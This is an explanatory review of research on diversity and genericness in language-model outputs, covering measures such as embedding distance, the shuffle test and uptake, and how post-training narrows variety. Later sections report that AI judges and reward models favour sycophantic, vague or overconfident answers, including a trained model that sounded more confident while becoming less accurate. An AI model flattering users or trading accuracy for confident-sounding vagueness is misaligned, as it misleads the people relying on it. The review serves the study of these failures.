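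Quality matters because random characters would score well on most of the measures above. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose effective semantic diversity, which in its simplest form is the number of different responses of adequate quality divided by the number of responses sampled. They tested it mainly on open-ended programming tasks, where a computer can judge both quality and difference. A program is adequate if it runs on every test input without an error, and two programs are the same if they give identical outputs.

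This choice can reverse a comparison. On an embedding measure, a base model's programs scored as more varied than those of related post-trained models, although very few of the base model's programs ran. When only working programs were counted, the post-trained models scored higher for variety.

For their main comparisons on code, however, Shypula and colleagues used a pairwise version that treats a working program and a broken one as different. As a result, a model that wrote one working program 16 times and a broken one 16 times would score about 0.52, while a model that wrote the working program all 32 times would score 0. For stories, they multiplied each pair's dissimilarity by the quality of both texts, which avoids this problem but relies on an AI judge for all the ratings.

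### How well these measures agree with people

Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt that differed as much as possible in content. Each worker then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times. This produced sets with high and low diversity of content, both with varied wording. The researchers collected 200 sets for each of three tasks, and ten other workers rated the diversity of each set. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and whether the set had high or low content diversity. A higher figure means the measure separates the two types better.

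| Measure | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding distance (Sentence-BERT) | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Human ratings were the most accurate on every task, and embedding distance came much closer to them than distinct-n did. For the Reddit replies, the best possible cut-off on distinct-n sorted 67% of the sets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Embedding distance sorted 79% correctly, and human ratings 81%.

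Distinct-n did far better in a test of sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often when it is raised. Its correlation with temperature ranged from 0.76 to 0.91 over the three tasks, compared with 0.69 to 0.81 for human ratings. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes form. A higher distinct-n at a higher temperature may therefore reflect little more than new wording.

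The test of content put distinct-n at a disadvantage because the researchers had encouraged workers to vary their wording even when repeating the same content. But language models can also repeat content in varied wording. Karouzos and colleagues found that EAD rose during post-training on story prompts while embedding distance fell.

Human ratings of diversity also have weaknesses. In pilot experiments, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of responses when the responses were poor, and they struggled to rate sets of more than ten. Tevet and Berant therefore had raters judge the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. All the responses were short, so the results may not apply to page-long answers.

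NoveltyBench reports a newer check on responses from recent models. BLEU and two other standard similarity scores diverged from human labels, and the paper's own trained classifier matched them better. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on 100 held-out pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. Because the classifier errs on a fifth or more of pairs, the count for any single prompt is rough. Averages over hundreds of prompts are more reliable, provided the errors don't favour one model's style.

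### Variety without specificity, and specificity without variety

Suppose an assistant comments on the student's essay sixteen times and gives the same reply about the smaller classes each time. The mean embedding distance is 0, the Vendi score is 1, and the number of distinct responses under NoveltyBench is 1. By every measure of variety, the assistant has collapsed, even though its comment is specific and addresses the essay's main flaw.

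Suppose the assistant produces sixteen differently worded platitudes, all of which would fit any essay. One praises the structure and suggests more evidence, another admires the tone and recommends a sharper conclusion, and a third asks for more counterarguments. Distinct-n would be high. Embedding distance would probably be lower, but it would still show some variety because structure, tone and counterarguments are different subjects. NoveltyBench might also count several groups.

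Even improved measures of variety could not show how specific a response is to its prompt, because their formulas compare responses only with other responses. A measure of specificity has to include the prompt.

### Mutual information

Mutual information, which Li and colleagues used to choose individual replies, can also describe an assistant's behavior as a whole. If X is the prompt and Y is the response,

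I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

H(Y) is the entropy of the responses to all prompts taken together, and H(Y|X) is the average entropy of the responses to a single prompt. Mutual information is therefore variety across prompts minus variety within a prompt.

Suppose two assistants each comment on four essays. The first picks at random from the same four platitudes for every essay. Its comments have an entropy of 2 bits overall and 2 bits for any one essay, so the mutual information between essay and comment is 0. The second always identifies the one flaw peculiar to each essay. Its comments also have an entropy of 2 bits overall, but 0 bits for any one essay, so the mutual information is 2 bits. A researcher who pooled each assistant's comments and measured only their variety would find no difference between the two assistants.

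In practice, long responses almost never recur exactly, so researchers can't count them as in this example. They have to estimate how probable a response would be after other prompts, and the result depends on which prompts they choose. A remark about school timetables carries a lot of information if the other essays are about the French Revolution, but almost none if they all argue for a later school start. High mutual information also doesn't guarantee a useful response, since an assistant that copied out each essay word for word would have the highest mutual information possible.

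### The shuffle test

The shuffle test applies the same idea without probabilities. Researchers score how well each comment matches its own document, then swap the comments between documents and score them again. The scores should stay about the same for generic comments and drop a lot for specific ones.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, applied this test to GPT-4's feedback on scientific papers. They split the feedback into comments and used an automated pipeline to find which ones a human reviewer of the same paper had also made. They then swapped the feedback between papers from the same journal and category. The overlap with an individual reviewer fell from 30.85% to 0.43% for journals in the *Nature* family, and from 39.23% to 3.91% for a machine learning conference.

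The drop rules out the hypothesis that GPT-4 wrote only generic comments, but it may still have written some. The measure is overlap with human reviewers, so a platitude that no reviewer wrote would fail to match both before and after the swap and would not affect the drop. About a tenth of the overlap at the conference remained after the swap, which suggests that some comments applied to several papers there. The pipeline also makes matching errors. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 82.4% in a human check.

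The choice of substitute documents determines how demanding the test is. "This is a thoughtful essay about school starting times" matches the student's essay better than one on the French Revolution, so it would pass a test with random substitutes. The competent page on school timetables and sleep that uses nothing she wrote would pass too. Both should fail if the substitutes are other essays in favour of a later start. *Interaction Theater* and *Poolwise* use versions of this test.

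### Conversational uptake

Education researchers have a measure that comes closer to engagement. *Measuring Conversational Uptake* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes uptake as building on what the other person has said, for example by acknowledging, repeating or reformulating it. Earlier research had linked teachers' uptake of students' contributions to higher achievement, but measuring it required expensive expert annotation.

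Demszky and colleagues automated the task by training a classifier to tell a teacher's actual reply to a student from a randomly chosen one. A reply's uptake score rises with the classifier's confidence that it is the actual reply. They call this score pJSD, for pointwise Jensen–Shannon divergence. The method is in effect a shuffle test on single turns of conversation. Of the measures they compared, only pJSD correlated significantly with the quality of instruction in all three of their educational datasets.

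*Edu-ConvoKit* (2024), a software library that includes the uptake measure, scores a teacher's reply only when the student has just said at least five words, because a reply can show uptake only if there is something to take up.

Repetition counts as uptake, which limits what the measure can reveal about an AI assistant. An assistant that restated the student's claim about grades, called it interesting and moved on would probably score well. Finding the flaw in her argument is also uptake, but the measure can't give it extra credit.

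### Rubrics

The most direct method is to have a person or an AI judge grade specificity on a written scale. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, had GPT-5.4 grade the specificity of chatbot feedback on student essays, using a scale from 1 to 5. Feedback gets a 1 if it "could fit almost any essay", and a 5 if it refers to the essay's actual content throughout and would need major changes to fit many others. GPT-5.4 was told to ignore correctness, overall quality and length.

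This scale matches the definition of genericness closely, but the judge is given only one essay at a time, so it can't check whether the feedback would fit others. The researchers compared GPT-5.4's other labels with human ones on a small sample, but report no such check for specificity. The judge also gave 99% of the feedback a 4 or a 5, so the scale did little to distinguish one piece from another. Students were somewhat less likely to call higher-graded feedback generic or repetitive, which is some evidence that the grades are meaningful.

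Human graders don't necessarily agree with each other either. Rai and Kovashka (2026), in *Generalizing Sports Feedback Generation by Watching Competitions and Reading Books*, graded coaching comments on a four-point scale of specificity. On 24 comments, their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.28, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of their disagreements were by a single point. Of two AI judges, one came within half a point of their average grade on 17 comments and the other on 9. These figures are only a rough guide because the sample is so small.

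The scale also rewards detail, which a comment can have without fitting the prompt. A comment earns the top grade if it links a movement to its quality and explains when or why a problem occurs. One model, trained on basketball and soccer feedback, was shown a video of a rock climber removing excess chalk from their hands. It replied that the shooter's ball was too far behind the hand, and explained how this affected the shot. A judge that reads only the comment could give it full marks for specificity, even though it describes the wrong sport.

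Rai and Kovashka designed their scale because the usual measure, similarity to an expert's comment, can reward vague comments. In their example, an expert advises an athlete to plant a foot earlier to stay balanced. "Your balance could be improved" is close to that advice in meaning, but it doesn't tell the athlete what to do.

### Which measure detects which property

None of these measures detects sycophancy. Flattery that quotes the student's sentence about grades would pass a shuffle test and score well for uptake. An evaluator can't recognise it as flattery without knowing whether the student deserves the praise.

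| Measure | Genericness | Low output diversity | Sycophancy | Lack of engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n, EAD, Self-BLEU | Not within a prompt; stock wording across prompts | Repeated wording only | No | No |
| Mean embedding distance, Vendi score | Not within a prompt; stock content across prompts | Repeated content | No | No |
| Contradiction between responses | No | Repeated claims | No | No |
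| NoveltyBench count | No | Responses that add nothing for the user | No | No |
| Effective semantic diversity | No | Repetition among adequate responses | No | No |
| Mutual information | Yes, relative to the other prompts chosen | No | No | Only if the reply ignores the prompt |
| Shuffle test | Yes, if the substitute documents are similar enough | No | No | Only if the reply would suit a similar document |
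| Conversational uptake | Partly | No | No | Partly; repetition also counts as uptake |
| Specificity rubric | Yes, as far as the judge can imagine other prompts | No | No | Partly; depends on the wording of the scale |

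## How much variety post-training removes

In November 2022, a researcher who publishes as Janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 put far more of its probability on a few continuations than the base model davinci did. This was true even in experiments with random numbers, where no answer deserves much confidence. Janus attributed this to RLHF, including in the essay's original title. The essay, now called *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), opens with a correction, because several credible sources told Janus that OpenAI never used RLHF on that model.

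*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that OpenAI had trained the model with a method similar to RLHF, using the same human feedback data. The model had effectively learned to imitate samples that people rated highly. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't cause its collapse, but human taste may still have, since raters decided what the model would imitate. A follow-up essay, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, presents early experiments in which text-davinci-002 collapsed more than RLHF models did. Some RLHF models had less concentrated outputs than base models.

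*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. On summarisation, RLHF reduced variety both among responses to the same prompt and across responses to different prompts, on several measures of wording and meaning. On general instruction following, the two methods showed no meaningful difference in variety. The RLHF models also coped better with inputs unlike those in their training.

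These results may conflict less than they seem to, because Janus mostly looked at a model's next-word probabilities, while Kirk and colleagues compared finished responses. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in the probabilities from variety in the responses, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

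### Following one family of models through training

Companies rarely release copies of a model from before and after each stage of training, but the developers of Olmo 3 did, along with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of these copies, called checkpoints, each with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They gave the checkpoints 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt.

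The checkpoints belong to three lines that start from one base model. Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. The developers fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. Models in the Instruct line answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their fine-tuning examples came from a wider range of sources. For the RL-Zero line, the developers skipped fine-tuning and DPO and applied reinforcement learning to the base model.

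The table gives the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's figure, averaged over the tasks.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 | Skipped |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | Skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety kept at the end | 38 | 34 | 93 |

DPO can remove only the variety that earlier training has left. The Think model entered DPO with 38% of the base model's variety and lost about a tenth of that, while the Instruct model entered with 62% and lost more than a third. The Think column alone would therefore make preference tuning look nearly harmless. Both models ended with almost the same amount of variety, so they differed more in when they lost it than in how much they lost overall.

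The −38 for Instruct reflects two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. The developers started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and fine-tuning it on a different set of examples restored 24 points. Karouzos and colleagues think the likely reason is that the second set had more sources, though they note that retraining a collapsed model may have its own dynamics. Nobody can separate the two explanations without an Instruct model fine-tuned directly from the base.

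RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety, but this may understate how much reinforcement learning removes, because these models had also learned less. They answered 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K correctly on the first try, against 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The loss of variety also depended on the type of reward. Models rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99% of the base model's variety, and models rewarded for code that passed its tests kept 88%.

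Karouzos and colleagues tested whether the Think models kept giving the same answer because they reasoned first. Making the models skip the reasoning lowered accuracy by between 8% and 32% on the tasks with checkable answers, but barely changed the variety of their final answers. The models had therefore lost that variety during training.

### New words for the same story

Measures of variety in wording and in meaning diverged most on story prompts. From the base model to the finished Think model, EAD, the length-adjusted count of different word sequences, more than tripled, from 0.23 to 0.80. Mean embedding distance, which measures differences in meaning, fell by almost two thirds, from 0.54 to 0.20. Whether post-training appears to increase or reduce variety therefore depends on which measure a researcher uses. The base model's low EAD may partly reflect repetition within individual texts,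 which is common when base models are sampled at a low temperature, as this one was.

On the Vendi score, 16 stories from the base model counted as about 6.9 different stories, and 16 from either finished model counted as about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. A reader who wants one story is better off with a finished model, but if many readers request thousands of stories between them, they may start to notice similar plots.

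The inference model that checks for implication and contradiction still scored the stories as logically distinct, as one would expect if they share a structure but describe different events. The Think line lost the most variety on questions about values (78%) and on TruthfulQA (79%), a test built around popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

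### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

Some of the lost variety comes from wrong answers and isn't worth keeping. If a model gets a sum right half the time, its 16 answers will include many different wrong ones, so a model that always gets it right will look less varied for that reason alone. Karouzos and colleagues therefore calculated mean embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 responses and once for only the correct ones.

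Suppose the distance among all responses falls from 0.30 to 0.12 during post-training, a drop of 0.18, while the distance among correct responses falls from 0.20 to 0.10, a drop of 0.10. On this accounting, 56% of the lost variety (0.10 / 0.18) is narrowing among correct responses, and the other 44% comes from making fewer mistakes.

The share of diversity loss that was genuine narrowing varied widely by task. It was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions such as word limits, and 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks. On two programming tests it was 38% and less than 10%. Critics who call diversity loss harmful and defenders who call it quality control are therefore each right about some tasks.

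The method needs an answer key, so researchers can't use it on the tasks people complain about most. No program can sort a base model's 16 stories, or its 16 comments on the student's essay, into correct and incorrect.

Shypula and colleagues reach a more favourable verdict on preference tuning by measuring how much usable variety a person gets from a fixed number of tries. They compared base, supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning versions of Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. When they took quality into account, preference-tuned models gave more usable variety than both supervised and base models, in stories and in programs.

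Suppose a base model writes 20 programs, of which four run, and all four do different things. A preference-tuned version writes 20, of which 18 run, but these do only six different things. The tuned model's working programs are much more repetitive, but its user still gets six distinct working programs instead of four. Shypula and colleagues found roughly this pattern for code. Preference-tuned models' working programs were less varied, but there were so many more of them that the total number of distinct ones still rose. The lower variety among working programs agrees with the narrowing among correct answers in Olmo 3. The disagreement is over whether that variety or the total number of distinct working programs matters.

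The pairwise measure behind the main code results inflates a model's score if about half of its programs run, but a base model whose programs almost never run gains little from this. For stories, an AI judge that favored polished, familiar prose would give preference-tuned models a different advantage.

### Similar answers from different companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) argues that switching to another company's assistant restores little of the variety lost in training. The researchers extracted 26,070 real requests with no single right answer from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. About 58% asked for creative content and 15% for ideas. The researchers tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests, collecting 50 responses to each request from every model, and report 25 models in detail.

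Each model's responses to the same request were usually very similar. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average cosine similarity between responses was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses to different requests.

Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had a similarity of 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two models gave an identical motto for a page about wealth and self-help, but both belong to the Qwen family, so that match is weaker evidence of convergence between companies.

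Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated part of the work with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When they asked for metaphors on 12 topics, the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805, close to the original result. They dispute what such a number means, because two answers to the same request share a subject, much of their vocabulary and often a format, so they will look similar even if the ideas have nothing in common.

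Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how similar responses are when their ideas differ. They took pairs of responses to the same request from the original study, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. They identified pairs with different ideas once by clustering embeddings and once by having an AI model label each response's main idea. The median similarity was 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, and between a fifth and a third of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

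Given that floor, an average of 0.71 between two companies' models could mean that the models usually have different ideas. An average of 0.82 is harder to explain that way. Pairs of responses in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains under the stricter comparison.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* asks models for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers and saw two main groups, one around rivers and a smaller one around weaving. When Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label a set of the original answers by content, 90.2% used a river, only 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used a variety of rarer images. The plot was wrong about the pattern, but the answers look even more concentrated after the correction. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they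 tried, and people have compared it to a river since Heraclitus.

Neither team knows how often people today would choose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but dropped it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

Even a firm result here could not establish that preference tuning causes the similarity. Jiang and colleagues did not follow models through training, and they leave open whether the similarity comes from the original training text, from post-training or from companies training on one another's output. Two models trained on the same synthetic examples could become similar without any preference judgements.

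### Comparisons with people and with web search

A base model is an odd standard for variety, since nobody knows whether its spread of answers is the right one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use human answers instead. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

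C = Σ q(a)²

Here q(a) is the probability of answer a. If people split evenly between two options, two people chosen at random agree half the time, so C is 0.5. A model that chooses one option 90% of the time has a C of 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Dividing the model's 0.82 by the human 0.5 gives a collision ratio of 1.64. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

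The researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups. Three of the models were too uniform, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9, while the fourth started close to the human level. On programming problems, two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's solutions, while two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike.

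Some of the extra variety could be different ways of getting the problem wrong, because the human programs were accepted solutions while the models' programs only had to parse as Python.

Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on human answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey, and on code all four moved towards it, from whichever side they had started. Small amounts of data could do harm, though. The model that had started close to the human level rose to a ratio of 2.22 on one survey before it recovered. A short proof explains the eventual improvement:

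|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

As the model's probabilities approach the human ones, the KL divergence and the gap in variety both shrink towards zero. But a small gap in variety doesn't imply a small KL divergence, because a model that splits 90 to 10 in favour of a policy has the same C as a population that splits 90 to 10 against it.

This case and the Think line both involve supervised fine-tuning, which reproduces the variety in the examples it imitates. Thousands of survey respondents supplied the examples here, while two AI models supplied them for the Think line.

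Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used web search as their standard of comparison. They asked 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, phrasing the questions on each topic in 200 different ways. They used a language model to split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims, then grouped claims that implied each other. For each system and topic, they calculated an effective number of claims with the entropy formula behind the Vendi score, replacing the eigenvalues with each group's share of the claims. A system that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, but it scores much lower if it makes a few of them constantly and the rest rarely.

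Scores rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5, two of the most recent models. Every system still scored below a modest baseline, the top 40 Google results for the topic's name. GPT-5, the most varied system, averaged 2,621 against 3,110 for search, which makes search at least 18.7% more varied. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) calls GPT-5 at least 18.7% less varied than search, but the gap is about 16% when measured from the search figure.

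Giving models web pages to draw on raised their scores by an estimated 657 points, from about 940. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so fall back on the same material. But they didn't check whether claims were true, and a small model that invents facts would gain variety from them.

The rise over time is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training steadily makes all output more uniform, because all of these models had been post-trained. But it doesn't rule out a large loss of variety during post-training, because the study included no base models. A newer assistant could make more varied claims than an older one and still make much less varied claims than its own base model.

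### Losing the default, or losing the ability

All the measurements so far concern how a model responds to ordinary requests. A narrow default might matter little if users could override it by asking. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training narrows only the default or also weakens what they call steerability, the model's ability to do something else on request.

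In one study, researchers used questions about everyday decisions in which two reasonable answers reflect opposite cultural values, such as individual choice and loyalty to the group. They trained copies of a model to favour one side, then asked about new situations in three ways: posing the question alone, telling the model which value to follow, and describing a value and asking which of the two answers expressed it.

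Supervised fine-tuning moved almost all default answers to the trained side early in the first pass through the data. The models' ability to answer from the other side when instructed started high but declined as training went on, as did their ability to recognise which answer belonged to which side. The same effects appeared under RLHF and DPO. For a given amount of training, they were worse when β was smaller, which left the model freer to move away from its starting point. Training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models' written answers also shifted, though more slowly.

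When the models failed to follow an instruction, they usually also failed to recognise the matching answer, so they were mostly not refusing. The loss was not permanent. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models that had almost completely lost both abilities and trained them briefly on the recognition questions alone. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the default changed little. The recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, which may explain part of the recovery.

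In the essay example, the student could get better feedback by asking the assistant to be harsh if training had shifted only its default behaviour. If training had also blurred the difference between a real objection and a stock one, she might get "the argument needs better support" in a sterner tone. The experiments don't settle which is the case, because Dierking and colleagues trained on one-sided data about cultural values, while companies mix many aims and would normally reward a model for following an instruction to criticise.

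### The share that belongs to preference tuning, and the missing measurement

Preference tuning is one of several contributors to the loss of variety. The clearest evidence that it contributes is the Instruct line's drop at DPO and the result of Kirk and colleagues for summaries. But in the Think line, training on a narrow set of examples to imitate removed more variety than preference tuning did, and one-sided examples collapsed a default without any comparisons between responses. Karouzos and colleagues also cite work that traces some of the loss to chat templates, the fixed markers that software wraps around a user's message. How much variety preference tuning removes depends heavily on how much the earlier stages have left, so a percentage measured on one model would mean little for another.

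None of these studies measures genericness directly. The closest evidence is Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF made summaries of different texts more alike, as stock phrases would. But RLHF also made summaries of the same text more alike, and the mutual information between prompt and response is the variety across prompts minus the variety within a prompt. Suppose variety across prompts falls from 10 bits to 7. If variety within a prompt falls from 4 bits to 2, the mutual information drops from 6 bits to 5 and the responses have become more generic. If variety within a prompt falls to 0.5 bits instead, the mutual information rises to 6.5 bits and the responses have become more specific.

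Schaeffer and colleagues also paired Hivemind responses to different requests. Two answers from the same model had a similarity of 0.111, and two from different models had 0.109. If each model had its own stock of all-purpose remarks, the first figure should be clearly higher. However, the requests covered unrelated subjects, such as a fictional religion and the oxygen in the atmosphere, and embeddings depend heavily on subject matter, so this comparison would barely detect stock remarks that named each subject. Researchers could measure genericness directly by running the shuffle test on the base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of one model, using essays that all argue for a later school start.

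## What reward models and AI judges favour

Critics say the training signal rewards familiarity, agreement and vagueness. Of these, rewarding vagueness leads most directly to generic replies. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and AI judges prefer answers that are vague, long, structured (with lists, for example), full of jargon or sycophantic, all common features of assistants' writing.

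### Pairs that differ in one feature

In ordinary data, vague answers may also be longer or tidier, so a reward model that scores them highly could be responding to those features instead. To separate these effects, Bharadwaj and colleagues built pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o answer a question, rewrite the answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

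GPT-4o had to make answers vague by touching briefly on many aspects of the subject so that they sounded comprehensive. To make a vague answer specific, it had to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. The paper gives the example of a question about the benefits of exercise. The vague answer is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." The specific one explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes.

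The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. Those for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions about natural language processing, because scientific questions need detailed answers.

They tested four reward models, all trained on a collection of preference data called Skywork, and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two figures for each feature:

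skew = pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version / all pairs

miscalibration = pairs in which the model and the human majority disagree / all pairs

A skew above 50% can be justified, because the exaggerated version may be better. A list, for example, can be easier to read than a paragraph. The researchers therefore compare a model's skew with that of the human judges. Miscalibration is a stricter measure, because a model and a group of people can each choose the exaggerated version half the time and still disagree on every pair.

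### What the models chose

On average, the reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, much more often than the human judges did. Their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs, so they were no better than chance at predicting which answer people would prefer.

The reward models also disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs. They chose the answer with jargon 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time, so the disagreement came mainly from people's dislike of jargon rather than from a preference for it in the models. The models picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. Their strongest preference was for structure, at 89.5%, but people liked structure about as much, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of those pairs. The models chose sycophantic answers slightly less often than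 people did.

The AI judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. AI judges now supply the labels in many preference datasets, so an assistant could learn from those labels to agree with users.

AI judges that rate answers one at a time can also give most of them the top score. *Poolwise* had three openly available models rate helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the most probable rating was 5 for between 55% and 77% of responses. If an adequate but vague answer already gets a 5, a specific one can't score higher.

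### A fault in the learned reward

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one of two responses was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn from these imbalances to treat lists and technical terms as signs of quality.

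On the constructed pairs, the reward models tended to choose answers with the five exaggerated features, while people tended slightly to avoid them (the average correlation between feature and choice was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people). Human preferences about vagueness were similar in the training data and on the constructed pairs, so the models' preference for vague answers is unlikely to come from a human one.

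This suggests that the problem comes more from the learned reward than from human taste. It supports the first claim about preference tuning as applied to reward models and AI judges, but not to the people who label the data.

The human labels for vagueness are a limited standard, however, because they don't show what ordinary raters prefer. Crowdworkers judged the other four features, but the vagueness pairs required expert knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those. They were researchers reading about their own field, and they knew what the study was testing. A newcomer who asked the same questions might prefer a broad overview.

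The three authors agreed fairly well on vagueness. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so their score of 85.7% means that about 57% of their verdicts were unanimous. Three people tossing coins would average 75%. The crowdworkers scored below that, with 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so the human majority is an unreliable standard for both. The reward models' miscalibration of 40.6% on sycophancy may mostly reflect disagreement among people.

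The pairs may also differ in more than vagueness. One pair answers a question about research on clarification questions, which computers generate when a request is ambiguous. The vague answer has labelled headings for data, methods, evaluation and applications, while the specific answer is in prose. The reward models preferred the vague answer, but they also preferred structure almost nine times out of ten, so the layout may explain the result.

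That answer is close to generic in the sense used here. It mentions an array of datasets, a range of methods and uses in fields such as education, and most of this would also fit a question about machine translation. But vagueness and genericness are different properties. A vague summary of a student's essay could depend on what she wrote, while a detailed stock comment on how to use topic sentences would fit any essay. None of the test questions asked for comments on a user's own work, so applying the result to feedback requires a further inference.

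The size of the preference is uncertain too. With 100 pairs, a skew of 61% for one model has a margin of error of about 10 points. Skew also measures how often the vague answer wins, but not by how much. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different assistants, because the optimum depends on how much the rewards differ. If vague answers win by tiny margins, optimisation will favour them less than the skew suggests.

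The models in the study are no longer new, but later research doesn't suggest that reward models have become reliable. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each matching a good response with a response designed to exploit one of 13 weaknesses in the scoring. The reward models failed severely on some of these weaknesses.

### Vague, hedged and confident

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may receive fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove false. A labeler can look up whether exercise reduces visceral fat, but she has little to check in the claim that it "supports health". If an answer makes five specific claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, it has about a 23% chance of containing at least one error, while an answer made up of generalities has almost no such risk.

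The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it fits some kinds of vague text better than others. In the essay example, "well-argued" is vague, but anyone who reads the third paragraph carefully can see that the praise is wrong. Such praise would escape a penalty only if the labeler didn't check it.

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalise responses that admit uncertainty, and often choose a confident answer that is slightly wrong over a hedged answer that is accurate. This might seem to conflict with a preference for vagueness. The essay infers that reward models learn to favour assertion over doubt, but it doesn't measure how raters respond to hedging.

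Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each token the Llama model used. As they raised the penalty, its average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, and its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. But its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The researchers conclude that pressure to write at length had turned into pressure to sound confident.

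The experiment is weaker evidence that reward models favour confidence in general. When the researchers trained the model without a length penalty, its stated confidence didn't change. If the reward model strongly favoured confidence, it should have risen then too. Hedges take up words, so a model trained with a length penalty may drop them just to shorten its answers.

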